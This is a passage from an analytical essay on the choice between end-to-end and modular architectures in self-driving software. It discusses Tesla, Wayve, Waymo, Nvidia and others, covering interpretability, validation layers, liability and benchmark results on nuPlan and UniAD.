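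Third, he wants the correction from a driving error to reach every part of the system. In a post on X quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". End-to-end training calculates these gradients by applying the chain rule through the whole network. He also mentioned timing, since hand-written code branches and takes longer to process some scenes than others, whereas one network can do a fixed amount of work per frame. He thinks the design is also consistent with the Bitter Lesson.

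These arguments don't all favour the same design. The puddle example is an argument against hand-written penalties. A learned planner could pick up the trade-off from the same recordings of human drivers if its object list included the puddle and a sight distance. The gradient argument supports joint training, which can be done with modules. Separately trained networks can also run in fixed time. Only the chicken example is an argument against a readable interface, because nobody would have thought to include a field for legs in the object list. Even then, a designer could pass the planner some learned numbers along with the list. Elluswamy makes a good case for abandoning version 11, but a weaker one for abandoning every readable interface.

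*A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a critical blog essay by qwagrox, suggests that a network that steers around a puddle might have learned to avoid any large, dark, reflective patch, including a sheet of black plastic. Elluswamy accepts that this kind of error is possible. He estimates that 30 seconds of driving produces about two billion tokens, or small units of input, from which the network must get two numbers right, one for steering and one for acceleration. Many coincidental patterns could connect the inputs to those numbers. Tesla tries to reduce such errors by using varied data. Its cars can supply 500 years of driving a day, and the company keeps the rare and difficult moments. More variety should remove more of these patterns, but it doesn't give engineers a list of those that remain.

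### Wayve and the Chinese developers

Alex Kendall founded Wayve in 2017 to replace what he calls AV 1.0, the chain of largely hand-engineered parts, with one network from sensors to motion. Wayve never had a large modular product of its own to replace. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall argued for this approach mostly on the grounds of generalisation, the ability to handle places and situations not in the training data. Journalists tried a Nissan running Wayve's software in Tokyo four months after Wayve's cars first drove there. When Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10 per cent of its best performance, and Kendall said each new market needed far less.

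This matters more to Wayve than to Tesla because Wayve sells to many carmakers, whose vehicles have different cameras, radar and lidar. Kendall said that more than 99 per cent of the cost and effort goes into training the common base model, which Wayve then adapts for each customer. Building an interface by hand for every combination of sensors would undo much of the saving from sharing that model. But Wayve's integrated driving software is still one module of the car to its customers, even if nobody can divide it further. Christensen's theory predicts more work for specialist suppliers such as Wayve as products mature.

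Kendall also opposes combining learned and rule-based systems. He said companies that do this often "get the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. But he accepted that Wayve can't just add data and hope that errors disappear, and that it needs an architecture that is safe by design and can support a safety case.

Three Chinese developers announced their own changes within months of version 12's release. In April 2024 Huawei presented ADS 3.0, which used one network to detect obstacles and another to handle prediction, decisions and planning together. In May XPeng announced what it called an end-to-end large model, which combined XNet for perception, XPlanner for planning and XBrain, a language model for interpreting unusual scenes. In July Li Auto announced a single network that went from sensors to trajectory, with a slower vision-language model to help in difficult situations.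 Huawei and XPeng had replaced hand-written planning but kept perception and planning as separate named parts, so by their own descriptions neither design was monolithic. Li Auto went further, but its network still output obstacles and road structure as well as the trajectory. It is unclear from the announcements how much an engineer could learn from any of these outputs.

### What engineers can still read

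Tesla's engineers can still get more than an action from the driving network. Elluswamy said the same model can produce a map of occupied space, other objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, and can answer questions in ordinary language about why it chose an action. Tesla also uses a version of Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs that an engineer can view from any angle. If the car is driving oddly fast, the engineer can check whether the blobs include the obstacle the car should be avoiding.

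But are these outputs part of the decision? In a modular stack the object list r comes first and the planner uses it, so a = g(r), and deleting a pedestrian from r can change the action a. In Tesla's network, as Elluswamy describes it, both come from shared internal numbers z:

r = h(z) and a = g(z)

Here an engineer could delete the pedestrian from r without affecting the car. A correct picture is evidence that z contains information about the pedestrian, but not that the car braked because of her. Elluswamy said that in the end only the control actions matter and "everything else is auxiliary". In his 2026 talk, he said Tesla can attach reasoning outputs during training and detach them when the car drives.

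The auxiliary outputs can shape z during training, even if they play no part in decisions once the car is on the road. Elluswamy said that they help the network predict the right action, because training it to locate vehicles encourages it to associate the right pixels with them. Written reasoning might be an exception, because it could influence the driving directly. He described a mode in which the model works through a difficult scene in text before choosing an action consistent with its reasoning. He presented this as something the model can do, but said that producing so much text in real time is difficult and did not say when customers' cars use the mode.

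Version 15 has a display called Reality View, which shows the car from above and behind. According to *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026), Musk attributed the images to a model with 1 billion parameters that generates them as video. The driving network has about ten times as many parameters. The display can help a supervising driver by showing the car's planned turns, but it is a poor record of what the driving network detected, because a video model can draw a plausible kerb even if the driving network did not detect one.

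Wayve's equivalent is Lingo, a language model that could drive and also comment on the drive. Kendall imagined regulators or engineers asking such a system why it had acted. When he gave the interview, the demonstrations ran on computers outside the car, so their explanations could not have caused the car to brake, even if they were accurate. He expected the next generation of hardware to run the demonstrations on board.

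Wayve may have kept a different kind of testable part. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's own architecture diagram but found no details of how it works. In 2024 Wayve had written about an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that could draw on additional sensors. A subsystem that can make the car brake would affect the driving decision, unlike Tesla's auxiliary pictures. Wayve referred to the subsystem's "latent representations", meaning learned numbers, so engineers may be able to test what it does without being able to read how it does it. Including such a subsystem seems hard to reconcile with Kendall's criticism of hybrids, unless he objects only to hand-written rules.

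### Koopman's and Cummings's objections

Phil Koopman calls end-to-end learning "seductive" for companies and "dangerous for safety". Yoshida quotes him as saying that with end-to-end learning, it takes much less work to get the first 90 per cent of a robotaxi service running. The improvement is easy to see in a demonstration, but the new system's characteristic failures appear only with experience. Koopman also says that a car with a new architecture is "a completely different vehicle", so a company can't assume that its old safety record still applies. He was discussing a possible change at Waymo, but the point applies at least as well to Tesla, which replaced its city software in version 12 and, by its own account, upgraded every part of the network in versions 13 and 15.

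Missy Cummings, who studies AI and robotics at George Mason University, expects such systems to do well in normal conditions and fail when a scene differs from their training data. She attributes this to compression, which discards detail from an image and adds uncertainty. She also thinks companies test too little, and wants anyone who claims a car can do something to have test results that support the claim.

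Cummings objects that end-to-end learning throws away too much of the scene, which is also Elluswamy's complaint about object lists. Both designs have to discard nearly everything, since the car needs only a steering angle and an acceleration. With an object list, people choose what to keep and can read their choice afterwards. End-to-end training may produce a better selection on average, but it leaves no such record. Cummings also speculated that end-to-end software caused the errors in videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic. She offered no evidence about what software those cars were running, so the speculation doesn't support her argument.

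Elluswamy and Kendall have both responded to similar criticisms, though not to these two critics by name. On interpretability, Elluswamy points to the auxiliary outputs. Kendall thinks the criticism was reasonable five or ten years ago but is now out of date because engineers have better tools. He also calls it "naive" to expect that anyone could trace what a complex intelligent machine does to one line of code or one cause. That partly concedes the point, but Koopman is asking for much less than that. He wants an intermediate layer that people can monitor.

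Tesla's reply on testing is more substantial. It trained a second network to generate the video that all eight cameras would record after any given steering or braking action. Engineers run this network in a loop with the driving network. They can replay an old failure, such as passing too close to a pedestrian, and see whether the newest version of the driving network moves away sooner. They can also make another vehicle cut across the car's path while keeping everything else in the scene the same. These tests give good evidence of what causes the car as a whole to act as it does, such as whether it brakes because of the other vehicle.

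The simulator is also a learned network, and it makes mistakes. In one replay that Elluswamy showed in 2026, a stop sign had disappeared. He told the audience that this wasn't the important detail, because the test was about a pedestrian with a dog. He was right about that test, but a company that relied on generated video would need a way to know which details were missing. Checking the simulator separately is a form of part-by-part testing. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest of Tesla's problems.

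Tesla also relies on whole-system results when dealing with regulators. In *Article 39*, its case for a European exemption, Tesla argues that its probabilistic way of choosing a trajectory is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". It offers collision statistics and over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities. This is the kind of evidence Cummings asks for, although it comes from the applicant. It would not help an investigator find out why a particular car braked late, and it does not settle Koopman's question about how much evidence carries over from one version to the next.

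### Why they switched

The companies say they replaced modular software because the new systems drive better, and some outside evidence supports this. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's software as a step change that removed much of the abrupt and hesitant behaviour of earlier releases. Even Koopman acknowledges that people found it worked a lot better. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the architecture, because version 13 arrived with far more data, more computation and sharper video all at once. For version 15 Tesla advertises a 25-fold drop in critical interventions, but Nedelea (2026), in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that the company gave no baseline. A jointly trained modular system with the same resources might have improved as much, but nobody outside Tesla can check.

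Lower cost explains Wayve's choice better than Tesla's. Koopman expects savings on labelling and on the code between modules, and Tesla did delete a lot of code. But Tesla now pays to find rare events among its recordings, assemble balanced test sets and run a simulator that generates eight video streams. Elluswamy called the test sets "very tedious work", and joked that learned simulators are great except that "you have to spend a lot of money". Tesla's auxiliary outputs may also need labels of some kind. Without the company's accounts, we can't tell whether its total costs have fallen. Wayve's saving is easier to believe because it can use one base model for many customers.

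Tesla can't have switched to end-to-end driving simply by copying its competitors, because most of them had modular systems at the time. Elluswamy still describes the approach as far from the industry consensus. The companies that followed may have been imitating Tesla. Nebot and Berrio Perez say version 12 showed many developers that the approach was credible, and the Chinese announcements came soon afterwards. But they came so soon that Huawei, XPeng and Li Auto must have started work before Tesla's customers had the software, though perhaps not before Musk's demonstration. When an interviewer suggested that version 12 had changed the industry's mind, Kendall gave more credit to large language models, which had made people curious about the whole technology. Competitors may therefore have been copying the success of language models as much as they were copying each other.

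Investors shared that enthusiasm. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modularity of their systems because they are selling shareholders a radical break with the past. Wayve had raised $2.8 billion by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). But Kendall chose his design in 2017, when, by his account, hundreds of meetings ended with someone telling him it was unsafe or impossible to interpret. Money doesn't explain that choice well, but it better explains how companies describe their products now and why a safety subsystem appears in a diagram with so little detail. Some of Wayve's backers are also customers, so they have other reasons to examine its system closely. Mercedes-Benz joined Wayve's latest funding round alongside Nissan and Stellantis, and in September 2026 it signed Wayve's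 third production deal in nine months, according to *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026).

Liability may have made it easier for companies to replace modular driving software. According to *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026), the Mercedes agreement covers driving assistance, not autonomy. Wayve's rides with Uber in London began under supervision, and Tesla's European submission counts the driver's ability to take over as part of the product's safety. Testable parts benefit a company less when its customers must catch the software's mistakes. The liability argument therefore implies that single networks would succeed early in Level 2 products, as they did.

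Liability explains Tesla's robotaxis less well. Tesla is responsible for how they drive, so it should want more testable parts in them than in customers' cars. Yet 网通社 reports that version 15 of its driving software for customers' cars is the same software that runs in the robotaxi fleet. Tesla may compensate with remote monitoring and a restricted service area, or it may have decided that maintaining a second, more inspectable system would cost more than the crashes it prevented.

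## Companies that kept inspectable parts

Waymo and Tesla are each responsible for how their own robotaxis drive, but Waymo has kept several readable parts in its software. Waymo also has far more at stake, with 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Mobileye, General Motors (GM), Bosch and Nvidia say they have kept readable parts too, mostly in products that still need a supervising driver. We can use these five companies to test whether liability is what keeps such parts in use.

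### How Waymo's system drives

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post of 9 December 2025, describes the software in its commercial fleet. The post is partly advertising, since a spokesperson told Jones (2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*) that the company wanted to show AI specialists how its technology differs from competitors'. It still gives enough detail to trace how the system handles the pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

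Camera, lidar and radar readings go first to the sensor fusion encoder, a network that combines them over time. It produces structured outputs that engineers can read, such as a list of objects and their attributes. It also produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. The pedestrian would be on the object list, and the embeddings might also record that she is leaning forward.

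According to Understanding AI, these embeddings probably resemble the ones in MoST, a Waymo research system from 2024. MoST still divided a scene into objects, but it learned in training what to record about each one, possibly including the position of a pedestrian's head and legs. If these embeddings work the same way, an engineer could tell which numbers describe a pedestrian without knowing what any of them mean.

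A second network, the driving vision-language model, runs alongside the encoder. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then on driving data to interpret unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a physically passable lane, where the model can signal that the car should turn around or go another way. The model would be little use for the pedestrian. Waymo says in an August 2026 post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, that such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space on their own.

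The world decoder takes the outputs of both networks, predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and proposes trajectories for the car. During training, its errors are also used to adjust the two earlier networks, so this is a jointly trained modular system. A separate validation layer then checks the proposed trajectory and should block it if it would hit the pedestrian.

The networks in Waymo's cars are small "student" copies of "teacher" models that are too large to run there. Waymo says the student has the same structure as the teacher. Without that shared structure, engineers might be able to examine the teacher's parts but not those of the model that drives the car.

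### What Waymo kept and what it gave up

Waymo lists three uses for the structured outputs:

- **Checking.** The validation layer can compare a trajectory with the positions of objects and the layout of the road while the car is driving.
- **Simulation.** A list of road users and their movements takes far less computing to simulate than full camera images. Engineers can make the pedestrian step out half a second later and let the other traffic react. Another model can turn the result into artificial camera and lidar readings where a test needs them.
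- **Training.** An evaluation model called the Critic searches recorded drives for bad behaviour. Structured facts, such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian, give it something definite to check, and training can then reward or penalise the driving model accordingly.

Only the first use requires readable outputs in the car. The other two make development cheaper, so they add to the company's own benefit from readable parts (b in the robotaxi example) even if its cars never crash.

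Waymo has dropped many other readable parts. The August post describes how developers once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. Waymo calls this "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes unmaintainable at scale. It now prefers a few large models that let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant, which is close to Sutton's view. Waymo may merge more parts. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said there was "no consensus yet if it should be one component", and Understanding AI points out that Waymo could remove the sensor fusion encoder if it stopped adding much.

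Waymo is much firmer about the validation layer, which it calls "non-negotiable for safely scaling at L4". The layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. But Waymo describes it as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Engineers can't read a learned judgement that a trajectory is risky the way they can read a rule that forbids passing within a metre of a pedestrian, and Waymo doesn't say how much of the layer is learned.

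The layer also lets some illegal driving through. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the American road safety regulator began examining whether a Waymo software update had kept its cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. Later that month, Rivers reports, Waymo recalled its whole fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A validation layer can't enforce a rule about school buses unless its inputs show that the bus's stop arm is out. Readable outputs should at least help Waymo's engineers find out whether the rule or the input was wrong.

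### Mobileye and GM

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving chips and software, has stayed closest to the classical modular stack. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says the company develops perception, planning and actuation independently. Its planner follows RSS, a set of safety principles that Mobileye wrote down instead of leaving to training. The main readable interface is a "sensing state", which contains the positions of road users, obstacles and drivable paths. Mobileye uses this approach in driver assistance and in Mobileye Drive, its platform for driverless vehicles.

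The company's case for a readable interface is statistical. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, divide a driving system's error into bias and variance. Bias is error that occurs because the design can't represent something important, such as the pedestrian's feet under the van. Variance is error that occurs because the system has fitted its training examples too closely. A sensing state adds bias but reduces variance, so the system needs less data. A monolithic network avoids that bias but needs enormous amounts of driving data to reduce variance.

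They illustrate the difficulty with a system that fails once in a million hours and needs to become ten times better. Suppose 1,000 rare situations cause all the failures, and each comes up once in a billion hours. A million cars driving an hour a day will meet about one of them daily. Engineers have to fix 900, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say would take around three years. That is too optimistic on their own assumptions, because the remaining situations turn up less often as engineers fix the others. The expected time is

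1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days

or a little over six years. They admit that nobody knows how rare situations are really distributed. The same problem also affects a modular stack whose perception module has never seen some unusual object. And if they are right about bias and variance, the advantage of a readable interface should shrink as companies collect more data, because data can reduce variance but can't restore what the interface discards.

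GM's design is closer to Waymo's. In *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy describes an encoder that GM trains end to end with the trajectory generator. Separate decoders turn the encoder's embeddings into maps and "tracks", which follow each object over time. The trajectory generator receives these readable outputs as well as the embeddings. Guardrails then check its trajectories against physics, the drivable area and safety margins.

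Agarwal also says GM wouldn't just put guardrails around a monolithic network because, although they would make it safer, engineers would still struggle to inspect and validate what is inside. GM plans to use one system as the basis for every product, from basic driver assistance to privately owned driverless cars.

### Bosch and Nvidia

Bosch's slide deck *ADAS end-to-end AI* shows a traditional stack with "manually defined" interfaces beside the company's own stack, whose interfaces are "learned by AI". Bosch trains perception, fusion and planning separately, then together. Bosch's *AI technologies for ADAS systems* says "architecture-guided training" will ensure interpretability, but Mathias Pillin does not explain how readable the interfaces are, so Bosch has the weakest claim of the five.

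Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, had planned a system for Levels 2 and 3, according to Autocar Pro's *Bosch and CARIAD use AI to develop software stack*. When they ended the partnership, Volkswagen Group announced driver-assistance technology for "up to Level 2".

Nvidia runs two complete stacks in the same car. One is a monolithic network that turns camera pixels into a trajectory. The other is a classical stack with its own perception and planning, and engineers can verify each of its components against an established car safety standard. In The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), Xinzhou Wu, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, says the classical stack checks the network's trajectory at every frame. Nvidia trains the network as a whole but excludes the classical stack, so training can't change the classical stack's interfaces.

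Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director at Nvidia, told the trade newsletter DVN (2026) that the company already had a classical stack that drove correctly but not always comfortably. That stack now checks trajectories that "it would never have come up with on its own". This works because checking a path is easier than generating one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a bigger role for the classical stack in a speech covered by TechInformed (2026). He said that an evaluator hands the driving over to this simpler stack when the system isn't confident in a situation.

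Herrtwich guessed that the filter rejects about 2 per cent of what the network proposes, and expected this to fall to 0.2 per cent. Even at that lower rate, if the network proposed ten trajectories a second, the filter would reject one every 50 seconds on average. Timing is another difficulty. Wu said classical stacks usually take several hundred milliseconds, while the network responds within 100. At 40 km/h a car travels more than 3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the slower stack may be checking a new trajectory against outdated information about the street. Wu didn't explain how Nvidia deals with this.

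The two Nvidia managers also disagree about whether the network is a black box. Herrtwich said it "is not truly a black box" because Nvidia selects and can trace the training data. Wu said it is one, though you can ask it what it is doing. Wu's description seems more accurate, because knowing the training data doesn't tell an engineer why the car braked late, and the model's answer may not match the real cause. Huang made a similar concession in Hawkins's *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*. "We don't know what it can't do," he said of the model, and he gave that as the reason the classical stack matters.

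### Information that bypasses the readable outputs

GM's trajectory generator receives both readable outputs, r, and embeddings, z, and Waymo's world decoder appears to do the same. The planned action is therefore

a = g(r, z)

The planner in a classical stack has only r, but this one can also use z, which may contain everything the encoder used to produce r and more. Training might teach it to ignore r almost completely, and the driving error would not penalize this.

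Suppose the object list correctly includes the pedestrian, but the planner relies on embeddings that represent her as a poster on the side of the van, so the car doesn't brake. An engineer reading the log would find a correct object list and blame the planner, although the mistake was in the embeddings, which the engineer couldn't read.

Elluswamy said Tesla's auxiliary outputs help its network learn, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give an example of how readable outputs can do this. An unusual farm vehicle appears at the roadside much more often than directly in front of the car. A network that has to label every vehicle learns from all those sightings, even when the vehicle doesn't affect the driving. This is a good commercial reason to produce readable outputs, but it doesn't ensure that the planner uses them.

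A validation layer answers part of the objection. If it uses the object list to accept or block trajectories, the complete system is

a = V(g(r, z), r)

Now the pedestrian's entry on the list can stop the car from hitting her, whatever the planner relied on. The list still doesn't show why the planner proposed that path. If the encoder fails to detect her, she may be missing from both r and z, in which case the planner and the check fail together.

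A check that shares an encoder with the planner can be much less useful than an independent one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the planner overlooks a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters and an independent check fails once in 1,000. Both fail once in 10 million encounters. If the check uses the planner's encoder and misses the pedestrian in half of the cases where the planner does, both fail once in 20,000. Waymo calls its layer independent, but the December post says the world decoder generates "signals for trajectory validation", so the layer seems to depend on the driving model for some of its information. There is better reason to expect Nvidia's second perception system to fail separately from the first, although a dirty camera could still mislead both.

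Engineers could measure how much the readable outputs matter. In simulation, they could delete the pedestrian from r while leaving z alone, then do the reverse, and see which change affects the planned path. The results would be much better evidence of inspectability than an architecture diagram.

### Does liability keep parts inspectable?

If companies keep inspectable parts because they have to answer for crashes, driverless products should have more of them than driver assistance does.

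| Company | What stays readable | What it trains jointly | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Objects, road elements, trajectory | Both encoders and the decoder | Level 4 in service |
| Mobileye | Sensing state and written safety rules | Little across layers, which it develops separately | Level 2, with a Level 4 platform |
| GM | Tracks, maps, trajectory | Encoder and trajectory generator | One design for Level 2 to Level 4 |
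| Bosch | Named modules, with unclear interfaces | Perception, fusion and planning | Level 2 |
| Nvidia | The whole classical stack | The end-to-end network only | Level 2, with Level 4 planned |
| Tesla | Auxiliary outputs | The whole driving network | Level 2 and Level 4 |

Waymo and the supervised products of Tesla and Wayve fit the hypothesis, but Nvidia and Bosch fit it less well. The Mercedes-Benz CLA with Nvidia's software offers what Nvidia calls "enhanced level 2" assistance, which the driver must supervise, yet the car still has the entire classical stack.

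Nvidia may be keeping inspectable parts to prepare for later liability. Wu called the two-stack design the foundation of Nvidia's Level 4 system, and the company plans to launch robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 (Nvidia, 2026). The explanation for Bosch is different. Its slides present modules as a way to sell the same software in entry, mid and high trims, which is closer to Clark and Baldwin's argument about the option value of modules than to an argument about crashes.

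Comparisons within one company are more informative because the engineers and the technical history are the same. Herrtwich said that Nvidia's AI stays much the same between advanced Level 2 and Level 4, while the safety structure and redundancy increase. The hypothesis predicts this. Agarwal said GM will vary the capabilities, the operating conditions and the standard of validation but keep the core architecture. GM's supervised cars would therefore have readable tracks too, perhaps because a second design would cost more than leaving them in. Tesla also uses one design for both kinds of product, but it put the monolithic network from its supervised cars into its robotaxis, so the more demanding product doesn't always determine a shared architecture.

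Tesla's driverless service is the clearest counterexample. Rides without safety monitors began in Austin on 22 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026). *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (Condon, 2026) reports that by September Tesla had more than 200 driverless cars and was adding Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over. Tesla's public account of the driving network doesn't include a validation layer, though the company may have one that it hasn't described.

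Tesla's small fleet might explain part of this. Suppose a validation layer costs $10 million a year to develop and maintain, and prevents 10 cents of crash costs per mile. It would pay for itself at 100 million miles a year, or about two million a week. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. Tesla's driverless cars had passed one million miles in total by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Over one million miles, the layer would have saved Tesla $100,000. The small fleet is only a partial excuse, since Tesla is planning for a much larger one and could have built the layer in advance, as Nvidia has.

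A company can also limit its liability by keeping a human driver. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), Tesla argued in California that its Level 2 cars should stay outside the state's rules for autonomous vehicles. A company that does this doesn't have to make its software easier to inspect.

Waymo's choices suggest a narrower hypothesis, that a company liable for crashes has reason to keep a final check that blocks dangerous trajectories, but less reason to keep a module inside the driving model just so engineers can see how a trajectory arose. Waymo has merged many such modules. Even the sensor fusion encoder may have been kept for its performance. It is the fast and accurate part of the system, and Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car.

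Nvidia could provide a cleaner test of whether liability protects the classical stack. If its filter's rejection rate falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent, each rejection will cost ten times as much in computing and maintenance. Carmakers will then have more reason to ask for a cheaper system without the classical stack. If liability does protect the stack, the stack should disappear from supervised cars well before it disappears from robotaxis.

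## Benchmark comparisons of modular and end-to-end driving

A carmaker deciding whether to keep a classical stack like Nvidia's needs to know how much the readable parts reduce driving quality. Researchers can measure this part of the legibility tax by testing different designs on the same benchmark. Results so far range from an apparent penalty to a clear benefit, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test, the training data or a single weak component.

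Kapse's October 2026 paper compares modular and end-to-end driving by reviewing published work, without running a benchmark test. It offers twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing between designs, about matters such as safety, operating environment and available data. Kapse applied the questions to ten systems from 1989 to 2023 and reports a correct or partly correct recommendation for seven. This result measures how well the recommendations matched the engineers' choices, not how well the cars drove, and the sample ends before Tesla's version 12. Kapse says the field still lacks standard benchmarks for comparing the designs.

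### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test replays a recorded drive, and at each moment the system plans where it would go next. The usual score is the average distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated car, and its steering and braking affect the situations it faces next.

Suppose a planner drifts 0.2 metres too far right in every half second of driving. An open-loop test returns the car to the human's recorded path each time, so the error never grows. In a closed-loop test the errors add up, and after four seconds the car is 1.6 metres off course and may be on the pavement. Another planner that safely passes a parked van one lane further out than the human did would get a very poor open-loop score because it left the human's path.

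Simulators differ in how fully they respond to the driving system's actions. NAVSIM takes a single four-second plan and plays it out against recorded traffic, so the system cannot revise it (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026, *Comfortably Stuck*). AlpaSim, used in *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), redraws real streets from wherever the car goes, but the other vehicles follow the recording and may run into a car that sets off later than the human did. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, an artificial world where traffic reacts to the car.

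*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) still found a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for planners that generate paths with diffusion or similar methods. The gap may not be universal, since *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Baniodeh and colleagues in which the two agreed more closely.

### The rule-based win on nuPlan

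nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used it to compare rule-based and learned planners in 15-second scenes. The simplest was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old that follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration:

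dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the desired gap, while a and δ are constants. In an example with invented settings, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target speed of 15, a desired gap of 15 metres, a = 1 and δ = 4. It accelerates at 0.24 metres per second squared if the gap is 20 metres and brakes at 0.76 if the gap is 12 metres. An engineer can find out why it braked by checking which term was largest.

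Dauner and colleagues also built PDM-Closed, which combines five speeds with three positions in the lane to produce 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path four seconds ahead and chooses the one that rates best on safety, progress and comfort. Both scores below range from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Design | Closed-loop score, with reacting traffic | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules, 15 candidate paths | 92 | 42 |
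| IDM | One rule | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, without seeing other road users | 54 | 86 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |

The open-loop winner, PDM-Open, receives only the centreline of the route and the car's own movement, so it would plan the same path whether or not a pedestrian was in the way. Dauner and colleagues then gave PDM-Closed a learned correction that altered only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never follows. This doubled its open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

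PDM-Closed's result on nuPlan is strong evidence against learned planners, but weaker evidence for modular stacks. nuPlan gave every planner a perfect map and the true position of every object, so it didn't test for perception errors, which are a major problem for modular stacks. PDM-Closed also chose its paths with a scoring rule much like the one the benchmark used, and it couldn't change lanes.

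Rule-based planners have since lost their lead on NAVSIM. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 89.1 for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, 93.1 for the learned, camera-based planner DrivoR, and 94.8 for human drivers.

### What UniAD gained from its readable tasks

The nuPlan comparison assumed perfect perception and varied the planner. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* came closer to measuring how much performance a system loses by being legible, because it trained UniAD with and without its readable tasks. The test was open-loop, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. It measured how far the planned paths were from the human driver's path and how often they would have led to a collision.

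The network had a collision rate of 0.773 per cent when trained for planning alone. The rate was 0.430 per cent when the planner also drew on readable outputs from tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction (forecasting which areas of ground will be occupied). But when each task had its own separate branch, the rate was 0.941 per cent, worse than with planning alone.

Removing occupancy prediction from the full system, and leaving the other tasks in, changed the results as follows:

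- **Collisions** rose from 0.430 to 0.717 per cent, or from 43 to about 72 in every 10,000 plans. That is two-thirds more.
- **Average distance from the human's path** grew from 1.004 to 1.014 metres, a difference of one centimetre.

On this test, the car planned better with the readable task than without it. Part of the benefit came from using the occupancy map to plan the path as well as in training. UniAD proposes a path, then shifts it away from patches the map marks as occupied. In a separate experiment, adding this step cut the collision rate within three seconds from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent, though the path moved slightly further from the human driver's. An engineer could therefore change where the car went by erasing a pedestrian from the map, which wouldn't work with an auxiliary display.

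Other open-loop results, by contrast, favour a less modular design. UAD, the planner in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), uses neither UniAD's chain of modules nor its hand-labelled boxes. UAD's three-second collision rate was 0.43 per cent, compared with 0.71 per cent for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast.

Neither result deserves much weight. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) notes that most end-to-end planners at the time relied on nuScenes for this kind of test, but Dauner and colleagues cite a simple network that got competitive path errors on nuScenes using only the car's own motion.

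Waymo's EMMA, from 2024, belongs to the same period. *Foundation models for autonomous driving*, by the Waymo engineer Vanhoucke, describes a large model based on Gemini that takes in camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a text description of the car's recent movement, and produces future waypoints. The description shows no lidar or radar input. Vanhoucke calls EMMA's results competitive on nuScenes and Waymo's own motion dataset, both of which consist of recorded drives. The results are therefore evidence that one general model can predict plausible paths, but they don't establish whether such a model could run a robotaxi. Waymo has since called models of this type too slow to do so alone.

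### Bench2Drive and the case of UniAD's steering

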